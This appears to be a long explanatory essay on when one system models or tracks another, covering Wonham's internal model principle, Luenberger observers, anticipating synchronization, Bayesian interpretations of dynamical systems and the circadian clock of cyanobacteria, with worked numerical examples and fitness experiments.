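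Autonomy is harder to remove, and Wonham argues that robust regulation implies it. Suppose that regulation remains perfect while the parameters of the source and the plant vary so widely that a given controller state can occur with any state of the source and any state of the plant. If the controller's next state is the same in all these cases, it cannot depend on the source or the plant. Wonham calls the assumption of such wide variation crucial, and it is much stronger than assuming that a controller tolerates small changes in its plant.

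*Error feedback and internal models on differentiable manifolds* (1984) gives a version for smooth nonlinear systems under similar conditions: the controller responds to error, tracking becomes perfect in the limit, and the system is suitably observable.

### When the signal stops

Under the autonomy condition, the source affects the controller only through errors in the plant, so when regulation is perfect, no signal from the source reaches the controller. In the room with constant outside heat, the disturbance still adds 2 units of heat and the controller still removes them, but the thermometer reads zero error. If someone cut the thermometer's wire at that moment, the integral term would stay at −2 and the controller would keep removing the heat. In the other example, the oscillator would keep swinging in time with the outside heat.

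Some cognitive scientists call this ability decouplability and treat it as a mark of real representation. A decouplable model can keep mirroring its source when the source's influence is cut off. Baltieri and colleagues note that decouplability is connected to the autonomy condition. Wonham illustrates the idea with Mark Twain, who learned as an apprentice on the Mississippi to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one in front of him.

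With the wire cut, though, the controller can no longer respond to change. If the outside heat rises from 2 to 3, the room settles 1 degree too warm. With the wire in place, the error would shrink toward zero. Until the heat changes, the connected and disconnected controllers are in the same state and do the same thing. Both correspond to the disturbance, but only the connected one tracks it, and someone watching before the change could not tell which one that was.

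Ashby warned that an influence may be present only in some states, and this is an example. The abstract theorem describes only the states in which the error is zero. It establishes the correspondence in those states, but the controller's response to an error created that correspondence and would restore it.

### The whole system or the source alone

Baltieri and colleagues separated the assumptions behind the abstract theorem to see what each contributes. They define a model as a map from one system to a simpler one. The map may merge states, but taking one step and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then taking one step. Every state of the simpler system must also correspond to at least one state of the original.

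Baltieri and colleagues' first three assumptions are the wiring given earlier, successful regulation, and a controller that is autonomous once regulation has succeeded. From these, they prove that the controller models the whole system, including the source, the plant and the controller itself. The map picks out the controller's part of each state of the whole system. They regard this result as the more basic one, but they caution that the model is a relation a designer or theorist can describe and not necessarily a mechanism inside the controller.

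The result also implies little about the source. The definition of a model allows a trivial case in which one part of a system runs on its own and carries no information about the rest. Concluding that the controller models the source alone, as in the traditional theorem, requires a fourth assumption, that once the system has settled, each state of the source goes with exactly one state of the whole system. This is the requirement, in the regulation condition above, that each source state occurs in A exactly once.

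Baltieri and colleagues call the fourth assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. It holds in the room with one integrator, because for d = 2 the only settled state is x = 0 and z = 0.4. But suppose the controller keeps two running totals of the error, z₁ and z₂, and sets u = −4x − 5z₁ − 5z₂. The error still goes to zero, and the sum of the totals still settles at 0.4. Both totals change at the same rate, so the difference between them keeps its starting value. For the same outside heat, they may therefore settle at 0.1 and 0.3, or at 0.2 and 0.2.

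This controller violates the fourth assumption, although it regulates perfectly and anyone could work out the disturbance from its state by adding the totals. It fails the definition of modelling the source only because it also retains information about its own past. A plant with a lasting memory that doesn't affect the error would cause the same problem. A system can regulate successfully without forgetting such things, so successful regulation alone cannot justify the fourth assumption.

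*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) presents a theorem that starts from a minimal definition of regulation, without the assumptions of the internal model principle. Baltieri and colleagues keep those assumptions and connect them to a different notion of model, in which a controller's states stand for beliefs.

### Noise and the autonomy condition

Even the third assumption, autonomy, excludes many ordinary controllers. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a controller that faces noise and has some margin for error. Suppose the room counts as regulated when it is within half a degree of the desired temperature, and small draughts constantly disturb it. The controller must respond to the draughts to keep the temperature within the margin. Its next state therefore depends on the room as well as on its own present state, even while the room is regulated, so the abstract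 theorem does not apply.

The correspondence still holds, but only on average. If the draughts average out to zero, the integral term in the linear example fluctuates around −2, and around −3 if the outside heat rises to 3. Noise also keeps a signal flowing from the room to the controller, so the controller keeps correcting itself. This makes tracking easier to observe in a noisy room than in a perfectly regulated one.

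Sepulchre and colleagues discuss a single-neuron experiment that shows what continued influence can do. In 1995, Mainen and Sejnowski injected an electric current into a cortical neuron in repeated trials, 25 for each of two kinds of current. With a constant current, the neuron fired rhythmically, but after the first few spikes the timing varied from trial to trial. With a randomly fluctuating current that was identical in every trial, the spikes came at nearly the same moments each time. The experimenters fixed both currents in advance, so the influence ran only from the current to the neuron.

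Sepulchre and colleagues attribute the difference to how the neuron responds to small disturbances. Under a constant current, nothing corrects a shift in the rhythm, so the shift persists. The same is true of an oscillator inside a controller once its input has stopped. The fluctuating current triggers each spike, so it repeatedly corrects the neuron's timing. They suggest designing controllers that match the timing of such events instead of reproducing a whole signal. This would require less exact calibration, but they acknowledge that no theory of this kind of regulation exists yet.

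## An observer that only watches

Control engineers also design systems that can follow a source without acting on anything. A state observer takes measurements from another system and estimates the parts of that system's state that no sensor measures. Luenberger, who introduced the idea in 1964, explains in *An Introduction to Observers* (1971) that engineers needed it because a controller often requires more information about a plant than the sensors provide. But an observer works the same way if nobody uses its estimates, and then the influence runs only from the observed system to the observer.

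### How the estimates converge

Suppose a body moves in a straight line at constant speed, and a sensor reports its position p but not its speed v. With a prime for the value at the next step,

p′ = p + v  v′ = v.

The observer keeps two estimates, p̂ and v̂. At each step it moves them forward by the same rule, then corrects both according to how far its estimated position was from the measured one:

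p̂′ = p̂ + v̂ + 1 · (p − p̂)
v̂′ = v̂ + 0.25 · (p − p̂)

The numbers 1 and 0.25 are the correction gains. Subtracting the estimates from the true values gives the errors, e_p = p − p̂ and e_v = v − v̂, which obey

e_p′ = e_v  e_v′ = e_v − 0.25e_p.

The error equations don't contain the body's position or speed, so the errors shrink in the same way wherever the body is and however fast it moves. In the general case, the source follows x′ = Ax, where x is the source's state and A is a matrix. The measurement is y = Cx, and the observer has gains L. The error then follows e′ = (A − LC)e.

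Here is what happens if the body moves at speed 2 and the observer starts with both estimates at zero.

| Step | Position | Estimated position | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 20 | 19.96 | 1.98 |

The eigenvalues of the error equation, which determine how fast the errors shrink at each step, are both 1/2. Because they are equal, the errors also include a factor that grows with time, and the error in speed after t steps is (2 + 2t)/2^t. The growing factor makes the error shrink slowly at first, but the repeated halving soon outweighs it.

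If a knock changes the body's speed to 5, the observer's speed estimate moves to 5. If someone resets the observer, its estimates return to the true values, and the body keeps moving as before. The observer therefore tracks the body, including its speed, which the sensor doesn't measure.

Without the correction, the observer would only be a simulation. A wrong starting speed would stay wrong, and the position error would grow at every step. A course handout from Purdue University calls an uncorrected observer impractical for this reason, so it adds the correction term.

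Larger gains can remove errors faster, but they also make the estimates more sensitive to noise. With gains of 2 and 1, both errors vanish after two steps, but the speed estimate is just the difference between the last two position readings. A one-unit error in a reading therefore puts the speed estimate off by one unit, compared with a quarter of a unit under the original gains. Luenberger warned that very fast observers behave like differentiators and become highly sensitive to noise.

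### A loop that leaves out the source

The Purdue handout calls the corrected version a "closed-loop observer". The loop runs from the observer's estimate, through the comparison with the measurement, to its next estimate. It does not pass through the body, which would move the same way if the observer were switched off.

Now suppose an engineer adds a motor and uses the estimates to steer the body. The speed obeys v′ = v + u, where u is the push from the motor, and the observer adds the same u to its estimated speed. The error is the true speed minus the estimate, so u cancels and the error equation is the same as before. Luenberger proved for linear systems in general that connecting an observer to a controller adds the observer's error modes to those of the controlled system without changing either set.

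An observer with an exact model tracks a body it cannot affect just as well as one it steers. The observer's feedback changes what the body does, but it does not change how the estimates converge when the model is exact. This is a problem for the view that a system can only model what it acts on.

### What an observer cannot track

If the sensor reports speed instead of position, the observer can learn the speed but not the position. Two bodies moving at the same speed, ten metres apart, always produce the same readings, so any error in the observer's initial estimate of the position remains.

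Engineers call a system observable if its measurements over a finite time determine its state (course notes *LTI estimation 2022*, 2022). The moving body is observable from its position, because two successive readings, p and p + v, give both unknowns. It is not observable from its speed. A source with n state variables passes Luenberger's test if the matrices C, CA, and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ together have rank n, which means that n successive readings determine the state. If the source passes, a designer can make the errors die away as fast as desired. Luenberger showed that this is possible only for observable sources.

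Course slides from Linköping University show that any unobservable system can be divided into a part that determines the measurement and a part that affects neither the measurement nor the first part. For example, when the sensor measures only speed, position is the second part. Observability therefore requires each part of the source to have a causal influence on the observer.

One of the Linköping examples is an exception. It has a quantity x₁ that obeys x₁′ = −x₁ + x₂, where the prime now marks a rate of change. An observer that measures only x₂ can run a copy of this equation, and the copy will converge to x₁ as the effects of their starting values fade. The two agree because x₂ is their common cause. Neither affects the other, so the copy does not respond if someone holds x₁ at a new value.

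Acting on the source would not help an observer estimate the state of a linear system, because anyone who knows the push can subtract its effect from the measurements. A push of known strength can reveal other properties, such as a coasting body's mass, which nobody can work out from its position alone. But the push doesn't have to come from the observer, as long as the observer receives a measurement of it.

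### Almost any system is an observer

The observer for the moving body contains a copy of the body's law of motion, which an engineer put there. Luenberger's more general result, given under the heading "Almost any System is an Observer", requires no such copy.

Let a source x′ = Ax influence a second system,

z′ = Bz + Gx,

where B is stable, meaning that z would settle to zero if the source were absent. Suppose that a matrix T satisfies TA − BT = G. The difference between z and Tx then changes at the rate

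(z − Tx)′ = Bz + Gx − TAx = Bz − BTx = B(z − Tx).

The second step uses the condition on T to replace Gx − TAx with −BTx. Since B is stable, the difference z − Tx decays to zero, so z converges to Tx, a fixed combination of the source's state variables.

Exactly one such T exists whenever A and B share no eigenvalue. All the modes of a stable system die out on their own, so if none of the source's modes do, A and B cannot share an eigenvalue. Every stable linear system that such a source influences therefore tracks some combination of the source's variables. A damped spring under an outside force is one example.

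Garden sheds are another. Let x₁ be the outdoor temperature minus its average, and suppose that it follows a regular wave, with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁. The temperatures inside two sheds, also measured from the average, move towards the outdoor temperature at different rates because one shed has thinner walls:

z₁′ = x₁ − z₁  z₂′ = 2(x₁ − z₂)

Solving for T shows that z₁ converges to (x₁ − x₂)/2 and z₂ to (4x₁ − 2x₂)/5. The first shed has a wave 71% as high as the one outdoors and an eighth of a cycle behind it, which is three hours if the cycle lasts a day. One shed's temperature doesn't determine the outdoor temperature, but both together do:

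x₁ = 2.5z₂ − 2z₁.

Anyone with a thermometer in each shed could use this formula to work out the temperature outside. They could also work out how fast it was rising, since x₂ = 2.5z₂ − 4z₁.

The sheds don't seem to compare a prediction with a measurement, as the observer of the moving body does. But *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* (2026) shows that the difference is only one of coordinates. Writing the estimates from the two formulas as x̂₁ and x̂₂, one finds that

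x̂₁′ = x̂₂ + 3(x₁ − x̂₁)
x̂₂′ = −x̂₁ + 1(x₁ − x̂₁).

This is an ordinary observer with correction gains of 3 and 1, in which heat loss through the walls provides the correction. If a feedback account of agency counted an observer's internal correction as the relevant kind of feedback, it would therefore also have to accept that a pair of sheds has that feedback.

Tracking in this sense is common and easy, but tracking well is harder. The paper shows that, with noisy measurements, a system of this kind matches the best possible observer only if its eigenvalues are those of the best observer's error equation. Anyone inferring the outdoor temperature from the sheds also needs to know how well the walls insulate and the shape of the wave. If the insulation deteriorates, the sheds still track a combination of x₁ and x₂, but the old formula no longer gives the outdoor temperature.

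*On the Existence of a Kazantzis-Kravaris/Luenberger Observer* (2009) extends the idea from linear sources to nonlinear ones, where T becomes a curved mapping instead of a matrix. In the proof, different source states lead to different observer states because the observer responds fast enough.

### Running ahead of the source

A driven system can even settle on values that its source has not yet reached. In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss described this effect, called anticipating synchronization, in a source whose own past affects it after a delay d:

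x′(t) = −ax(t) + f(x(t − d))

Here a is a positive number and f can be a function that makes x chaotic. The second system receives x without the delay:

y′(t) = −ay(t) + f(x(t))

At time t + d, the source's equation is x′(t + d) = −ax(t + d) + f(x(t)). Subtracting this from the equation for y cancels the f terms, so the difference e(t) = y(t) − x(t + d) obeys e′ = −ae and decays to zero. So y settles on the value that x will have a time d later.

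Because of the delay, the source's recent history already determines what it will do over the next stretch of length d, and y settles on a function of that history, so no information travels backwards in time. If someone pushes the source unexpectedly, y will have settled on the future the source would have had without the push. The resulting error decays at the same rate as any other.

Pyragienė and Pyragas (2011) point out two drawbacks of this scheme. The source must have an internal delay, and the lead over the source always equals that delay. A second scheme works for a source without a delay, x′ = g(x), by putting the delay in the driven system:

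y′(t) = g(y(t)) + k(x(t) − y(t − τ))

If y(t) = x(t + τ), the last term is zero and y obeys the same law as the source. For a chaotic source, this solution is stable only when the delay τ is small enough. However, *Dynamic Long-Term Anticipation of Chaotic States* reports that enlarging the driven system allowed it to lead the source by several times the delay. Physical Review Focus' *Anticipating Chaos* describes an experiment in which one laser appeared to anticipate the chaotic fluctuations of another, but some experts doubted the result.

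The cognitive scientists Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey argued in 2010 that this kind of anticipation needs no internal model. In their view, a system can anticipate because of how it is coupled to its source, without simulating the future.

One way to test this claim is to cut the connection. Without the f term, y in the first scheme decays to zero instead of mirroring the source, so it lacks decouplability. That supports Stepp and Turvey. In the second scheme, removing the correction leaves y′ = g(y), a complete copy of the source's law. The copy keeps running by itself, although in a chaotic system any small error eventually makes it diverge from the source. The second scheme is an observer that compares each measurement with an estimate it made earlier, and it contains a model in the same sense as the observer of the moving body.

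Stepp and Turvey are right that the first scheme runs no simulation, but even this scheme depends on a built-in match with the source's law. If the driven system's version of f is 10% too weak, y settles on 90% of the source's future value, and if that version has the wrong shape, y settles on something else. When the match is right, y also mirrors the source's changes of state, which makes y a structural model.

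### When a state counts as a belief

The sheds track the weather, but few people would say that a shed has beliefs about it. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when it is consistent to describe a system as having beliefs. They start with a machine that has only states, inputs and a rule for the next state, so it takes no actions.

An interpretation map assigns a belief to each state of the machine, in the form of a probability distribution over some hidden variable h. The interpretation also includes an assumed model of how h changes and produces the inputs. Suppose the machine moves from state y to y′ when it receives the input s. The interpretation is consistent if the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires:

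ψ(h | y′) = P(h, s | y) / P(s | y)

Here ψ(h | y′) is the probability of h under the belief assigned to y′. The probabilities on the right come from the old belief and the assumed model. If the old belief rules out the input, the rule does not restrict the new belief.

One of their machines keeps a count n, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, each equally likely at first. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2ⁿ to 1. Assigning these odds to the count n gives a consistent interpretation.

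It is equally consistent to interpret the two possible chances as 3/4 and 1/4, which makes the odds 3ⁿ to 1. Nothing in the machine's workings favours one interpretation over the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this, but they allow that wider facts, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, might decide between them.

The same interpretation remains consistent even if the counter's inputs come from a door instead of a coin, so that it adds one when the door opens and subtracts one when it closes. Virgo and colleagues want this result, because a system can reason correctly from false beliefs. But it means that an interpretation map does not show that a system tracks anything. Luenberger's theorem does guarantee tracking, though it does not assign beliefs.

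The definition is very strict in another respect. If a machine with discrete states has some chance, however small, of moving from any state to any other under every input, consistency requires every state it might reach to have the same belief. Only trivial interpretations then exist, in which the belief never depends on the state. This would be true even of a machine that followed its source almost perfectly but had a fault once in a million steps that could send it to any state. Virgo and colleagues expect similar definitions to exist for approximate reasoning, which would suit physical systems better.

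They call a machine together with an interpretation a "reasoner", and suggest reserving "agent" for a system whose interpretation also includes deliberate actions and possibly goals. Under these definitions, one-way influence is enough for reasoning but not for agency.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* applies a related idea to systems that act. It replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities and counts a system as a good regulator if the system and its environment can stay within some chosen set of joint states. The theorem shows that an onlooker can then interpret the system as having consistent beliefs about its environment. But the proof doesn't require the environment to respond to the system's actions. The observer of the moving body therefore counts as a good regulator if the chosen set is the states in which its estimate is within one unit of the truth, even though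 the observer regulates only its own error.

A doorstop is also a good regulator by this definition. It has only one state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. The paper treats this as a trivial model that an observer need not take seriously.

### Models that ignore their observations

Interpretation maps can also be used to compare a Bayesian reasoner with the internal models of control theory. Baltieri and colleagues proved that every model in their control-theory sense gives a filtering interpretation, in which the hidden variable can change over time. Their proof also uses sets of possibilities, where the belief assigned to a model state is the set of all source states that correspond to it.

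A twelve-hour clock is a simple example of such a model, where the thing modelled is a 24-hour day. A reading of 3 corresponds to the belief that the time is either 3 a.m. or 3 p.m., and an hour later the belief is that it is either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m.

Interpretations of this kind have two special features. First, the beliefs never overlap, since no hour of the day belongs to two readings. The coin counter's beliefs do overlap, because both kinds of coin remain possible at every count. Second, observations don't affect how the beliefs change, because the clock moves from 3 to 4 whatever the sky looks like.

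This second feature, ignoring the sky, is consistent with Bayes' rule even though a glance outside would distinguish 3 a.m. from 3 p.m. Baltieri and colleagues assign the clock a less exact picture of the day, in which 3 a.m. may lead to either 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. Under that assumption, knowing whether it is now morning or afternoon does not help predict the next hour.

They conclude that control theory's definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view and that filtering interpretations are more general. The observer of the moving body, for example, runs by itself once its errors reach zero, as control theory's definition requires. But if something then knocks the body, the measurements change the observer's estimates, and only a filtering interpretation can describe that change.

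## Clocks that agree by coincidence and clocks set by the sun

Alfred Harwood describes two clock faces, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. If both keep correct time, each position of the hands in Aberystwyth corresponds to one position in Brighton, and the two change in step. Each clock is then a structural model of the other, although neither affects the other. If someone moves the hands in Brighton, the clock in Aberystwyth carries on as before and the two no longer match.

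The pair meets the conditions of the abstract internal model principle, so the theorem doesn't distinguish these clocks from a controller that reached the right behaviour by correcting its errors, but an intervention does.

Suppose both clocks set themselves by a radio signal. Altering the signal moves both sets of hands, but moving one clock's hands still has no effect on the other. Each clock tracks the signal, and the two agree because they share that cause.

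Without a signal between them, the clocks agree only as long as both run regularly. If the one in Brighton stopped at random moments, the one in Aberystwyth could not follow it. The sun is very regular, so a good clock that nobody set could match it for months. An organism's chemistry keeping time with the sun is therefore weak evidence that it tracks the sun. To test whether it does, biologists have to change the light the organism receives.

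### A clock made of three proteins

*Computational modelling unravels the precise clockwork of cyanobacteria* lists the three properties by which biologists define a daily clock as "circadian". The clock keeps oscillating in constant conditions, its period hardly changes with temperature, and a cycle of light and darkness can synchronise it, a process called entrainment. Warmth speeds up most chemical reactions, so a clock that did not compensate for temperature would gain time in summer.

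One of the best understood circadian clocks belongs to *Synechococcus elongatus*, a single-celled cyanobacterium that lives by photosynthesis. Its clock consists of three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. Six copies of KaiC form a ring, which gains and loses phosphate groups over about a day.

1. KaiA binds to KaiC and speeds up the attachment of phosphate groups.
2. When KaiC carries enough phosphate, KaiB binds to it and takes KaiA out of action.
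3. Without KaiA, KaiC gradually loses its phosphate.
4. KaiB then lets go, KaiA becomes available again, and the cycle restarts.

This is a feedback loop between the phosphate on KaiC and the activity of KaiA. Neither the sun nor the rest of the cell is part of it. *Are There Circadian Clocks in Non-Photosynthetic Bacteria?* describes how the three purified proteins keep a daily rhythm in a test tube with added ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. This rhythm is temperature-compensated and synchronises to a 24-hour cycle of warm and cool. When researchers put all three proteins into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, KaiC again gained and lost phosphate in a daily rhythm, but KaiC alone did not.

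In constant light, with nothing outside to set it, the clock of an ordinary *S. elongatus* cell has a period of about 25 hours, called its free-running period. After 12 cycles without a signal, the clock would be about 12 hours behind the sun, with its night in the middle of the day. Johnson's 2004 review, *Circadian Clocks in Cyanobacteria*, reports that the rhythm continues even in cells that divide every 6 to 12 hours. A new cell therefore inherits its parent's time, and it may divide before it has lived through a whole day.

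### How light resets the clock

Biologists measure the effect of light on a biological clock with a phase-response curve. They keep organisms in constant conditions, give them a pulse of light or darkness at different points in the clock's cycle, and record how far each pulse shifts the later rhythm. The curve plots the shift against the point in the cycle when the pulse was given. In many organisms tested in constant darkness, a light pulse early in the clock's night delays the clock, a pulse late in its night advances it, and a pulse during its day has little effect.

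A curve of this shape corrects errors. Light during the clock's early night means the clock is ahead of the sun and needs a delay. Light during its late night means the clock is behind and needs an advance.

*S. elongatus* needs light to keep up a strong rhythm, so biologists test it in constant light. Johnson reports that extra light pulses hardly shift the clock under these conditions, but pulses of darkness shift it strongly. An experimenter who tried only light pulses might have concluded that light has no effect on the clock. Ashby warned about this kind of mistake, which can happen when an influence appears only in some states.

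A worked example shows how resetting keeps a clock with the wrong period in step. Suppose that a clock has a free-running period of 25 hours and lives in a 24-hour cycle of light and darkness. At each dawn, let the light remove half of the clock's lateness, a simplified stretch of a phase-response curve. The clock then falls another hour behind before the next dawn. If L is its lateness in hours,

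L′ = L/2 + 1,

which settles at L = 2. Now an experimenter moves the whole light cycle six hours earlier, so the clock is suddenly eight hours late.

| Dawn after the change | Hours late | Light moves the clock forward by | Hours late without resetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 1.38 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.19 | 1.09 | 13 |

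By the sixth dawn the clock is almost back to its usual two hours, while a clock that isn't reset has drifted further away. Changing the clock's state instead would not affect the lamps. The clock therefore tracks the light cycle, and the influence runs only one way.

The two-hour lag never disappears, because the 25-hour clock needs an hour's correction every day and gets it only by being late. It is like an observer whose copy of its source's law is slightly wrong. In general, the lateness settles at 2(τ − T), where τ is the clock's free-running period and T is the length of the light cycle. In a 24-hour day, a 22-hour clock would run four hours early. In a 22-hour day, it would be on time and the 25-hour clock would be six hours late.

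A constant offset does no harm by itself. If the clock always reaches a certain chemical state two hours after dawn, a gene that should switch on then can respond to that state. The offset causes trouble when it differs from the one that suits the rest of the cell.

*The cyanobacterial circadian clock follows midday in vivo and in vitro* reports that the real clock in *S. elongatus* keeps a fixed relation to the middle of the day, rather than simply following dawn. The experiment put cells under computer-controlled lamps for five cycles, with different day lengths for different cells, and then measured their rhythms in constant light. If the lamps always come on at 6 a.m. and the day lengthens from 10 to 14 hours, midday moves from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m., and the rhythm moves two hours later with it. The clock therefore tracks something more specific than light. Cells from long and short days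 can have the same clock state at midday, so that state alone doesn't show when dawn was.

Johnson notes that a chemical that blocks photosynthesis can mimic a pulse of darkness, which suggests that light reaches the clock partly through photosynthesis, though he thought it too early to conclude this. The clock in turn seems to affect how much photosynthesis the cell can do. If both are right, the clock and the cell's metabolism form a feedback loop.

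In organisms that can move, a loop may even include the light they receive. *Algae Know the Time of Day* (Suzuki and Johnson, 2001) lists movement towards or away from a stimulus among the daily rhythms of algae. An alga that swims into the shade at a certain hour changes the light that sets its clock. The sun stays outside both loops, and so do laboratory lamps, because the experimenter fixes their schedule.

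### Whether keeping time pays

The clock affects nearly everything that *S. elongatus* does. Researchers inserted a gene for light production at random places in its genome, and every colony that glowed brightened and dimmed in a daily rhythm. Most genes are most active during the clock's day. One gene that peaks at night encodes an enzyme that oxygen inhibits, and Johnson suggests that this timing protects the enzyme from the oxygen that photosynthesis releases. The clock also slows cell division early in its night, even in constant light.

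None of this proves that good timekeeping helps the cell. In *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution*, Jabbur, Dani and colleagues (2024) warn other clock researchers against assuming that a widespread trait must be useful. They regard competition over many generations as the best test because it measures reproduction directly.

Ouyang, Andersson and colleagues (1998), in *Resonating circadian clocks enhance fitness in cyanobacteria*, ran the first such test. They used ordinary *S. elongatus*, with its 25-hour clock, and mutants with periods of about 22 and 30 hours. They mixed two strains in roughly equal numbers, grew them together under a fixed light cycle, and diluted the culture every eight days to keep it growing. *The Circadian Clock Improves Fitness in the Fruit Fly, Drosophila melanogaster* reports that the competition lasted about 50 generations.

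| Light cycle | Strain that took over |
|---|---|
| 11 hours light, 11 hours dark | 22-hour mutant |
| 12 hours light, 12 hours dark | Ordinary strain (25 hours) |
| 15 hours light, 15 hours dark | 30-hour mutant |
| Constant light | None |

All three cycles gave the cells equal amounts of light and darkness in the long run, so the winners did not simply get more energy. The mutations had not made the cells generally weaker either, because each mutant beat the ordinary strain when the cycle suited it. The strains also grew at about the same rate when kept apart. Ma, Woelfle and Johnson (2012) review these tests in *An Evolutionary Fitness Enhancement Conferred by the Circadian System in Cyanobacteria*.

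*A Model for the Enhancement of Fitness in Cyanobacteria Based on Resonance* (Gonze, Roussel and Goldbeter, 2002) offers an explanation for why a badly timed clock matters only when a competitor is present. In the model, cells grow only in the light and release a growth inhibitor when their clocks are in the day phase. The inhibitor stops growth only in cells whose own clocks are still in the night phase.

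When the 30-hour mutant and the ordinary strain grow together in a 24-hour cycle, the ordinary cells begin their day as the light comes on and start releasing the inhibitor. The mutants are late, so they are still in their night for the first hours of light, and the inhibitor stops them from growing. If the mutants are alone, they can grow during those hours, because the inhibitor from the day before has broken down by dawn and no cells are releasing more.

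The model predicts that the two strains will do equally well in a cycle of about 28 hours, close to the midpoint between their periods. A rival model, in which the strains competed for food, could not reproduce the results in constant light. In 2004, however, Johnson said that no experiment had confirmed the inhibitor.

In 2004, Mark Woelfle and colleagues from the same laboratory tested cells with no working clock. When 12 hours of light alternated with 12 of darkness, the ordinary strain rapidly outcompeted a clockless one. In constant light, the clockless strain grew slightly better, according to Johnson, quoted in Scientific American's *Clocks in Bacteria II* (2006). Vanderbilt University's *Testing the fitness of biological clocks* (2004) adds that a strain with a damped, or weakened, rhythm also lost in the light–dark cycle, but by a smaller margin.

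Some biologists had proposed that a clock, besides matching the outside cycle, may also help a cell by ordering its internal processes, for instance by keeping incompatible reactions apart. That second benefit should have remained in constant light, but in these experiments it didn't, which is why *Spectres of Clock Evolution* calls the outcome unexpected. More recently, *Mutations in the circadian cycle drive adaptive plasticity in cyanobacteria* reported that a population grown for 1,200 generations in continuous light produced a strain with a very large gain in fitness, through mutations in its circadian control. For this organism, a clock seems to be useful only when there is an outside cycle to match.

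Antony Dodd and colleagues ran similar tests in 2005 on thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*. In a 24-hour cycle, plants with disabled clocks grew more slowly and gained less weight than ordinary plants. The team also grew mutants with short and long periods in light cycles that did or did not match those periods. *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* reports that 20-hour and 28-hour cycles reduce this species' chlorophyll, carbon fixation, growth and survival.

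When Dodd and colleagues grew short-period and long-period plants side by side, fewer died among those whose clocks matched the cycle. The clock had no consistent effect on deaths among plants grown only with others of the same type. The experiment lasted less than a generation, so it measured survival and growth but could not show which genes would spread.

The evidence from animals is less clear. In mouse populations kept in outdoor enclosures, the share of gene copies carrying a mutation that shortens the clock's period fell from 50% to 20% over 14 months. But the mutated enzyme also acts on many proteins outside the clock. Ordinary fruit flies outcompeted flies lacking a clock gene even in constant light, where neither kind kept a daily rhythm of activity, so some of the mutants' disadvantage probably had nothing to do with timing. The cyanobacteria provide the strongest evidence because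 changing which strain's clock matched the cycle also changed which strain won.

Jabbur and colleagues describe hamsters with 22-hour clocks that synchronised to a 24-hour light cycle with the wrong offset and became seriously ill. They stayed healthy in a 22-hour cycle. Hamsters with 20-hour clocks could not synchronise to the 24-hour cycle at all, and they also stayed healthy. In a laboratory with no predators and plenty of food, synchronising with the wrong offset can apparently be worse for an animal than not synchronising.

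### Does the clock represent the time of day?

Biologists often write as if the clock represented the time of day. Suzuki and Johnson put the claim in their title, and Jabbur and colleagues describe the clock's original benefit as "an internal estimate of external time". The philosopher William Bechtel has defended this way of speaking. In his view, a state is a representation only if it carries information and some other part of the organism uses it to fit its behaviour to whatever the information is about. The clock meets both conditions, because its state carries information about the time of day and the mechanisms that control genes and cell division respond to that state in a way that suits the hour.

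Bechtel's condition separates the clock from the garden sheds, whose temperatures track the weather though nothing in the sheds uses those temperatures. The clock is also decouplable, since it keeps mirroring the day for a while after the light stops changing.

Some animals rely on their internal clocks in the wild. Patricia DeCoursey destroyed the brain region that contains the main clock in some chipmunks and tracked them by radio. They still spent the night in their burrows but moved about more, and predators killed more of them than of the chipmunks with intact clocks. She suspected that the movement gave them away to weasels. A chipmunk in a dark burrow can't tell from the light that it is night, so an intact animal must be relying on its clock to keep still.

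The main objection is that "an oscillator entrained by light" explains as much as a representation would. Gonze and colleagues model the clock as a modified van der Pol oscillator, a set of equations that originally described electrical circuits, with an added term for light. The model reproduces the free-running rhythm, the entrainment and the outcomes of the competitions, and nothing in the equations stands for a belief or an estimate. An oscillator set by earlier days explains even the chipmunk's quiet night. If the equations predict all of this behavior, calling a state of the oscillator a representation may add only a label.

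The objection is right about prediction, but the oscillator alone doesn't determine whether a given state comes at a good or a bad time. The 30-hour mutant has the same clock in a 24-hour cycle as in a 30-hour one, but it is badly timed only in the 24-hour cycle. To explain why it loses in that cycle, Gonze and colleagues have to compare the clock's day with the actual period of light and add rules for what the cell does in each. Those rules fill the role that Bechtel assigns to the user of a representation. A sceptic can still call the result a bad phase angle, meaning a bad offset between clock and light, without mentioning error. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a harmful mismatch should be called a mistake about the time.

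Neither side of this dispute needs the clock to affect the sun. Bechtel's condition requires the clock to influence the organism, and the sceptic's equations include light only as an input. A defender of feedback accounts could point instead to natural selection, which forms a loop. Clocks affect how well cells reproduce, and reproduction affects which clocks are common in later generations. This loop may explain why most *S. elongatus* cells have a period near 24 hours, but it doesn't correct the clock in any individual cell. A mutant with a 30-hour clock may do badly in a 24-hour day, and its descendants inherit the same clock.

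## A bicycle spring and a rock on a beach

The formal criteria of the abstract internal model principle count a controller as a model of its source if the controller's next state depends only on its present state and different source states go with different controller states. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that these criteria are far too easy to meet, since a bicycle's suspension spring would count as a model of the ground and a rock on a beach as a model of the sea. In both examples the source influences the controller but not the reverse, so they also help to show whether one-way influence is what keeps something from being a model.

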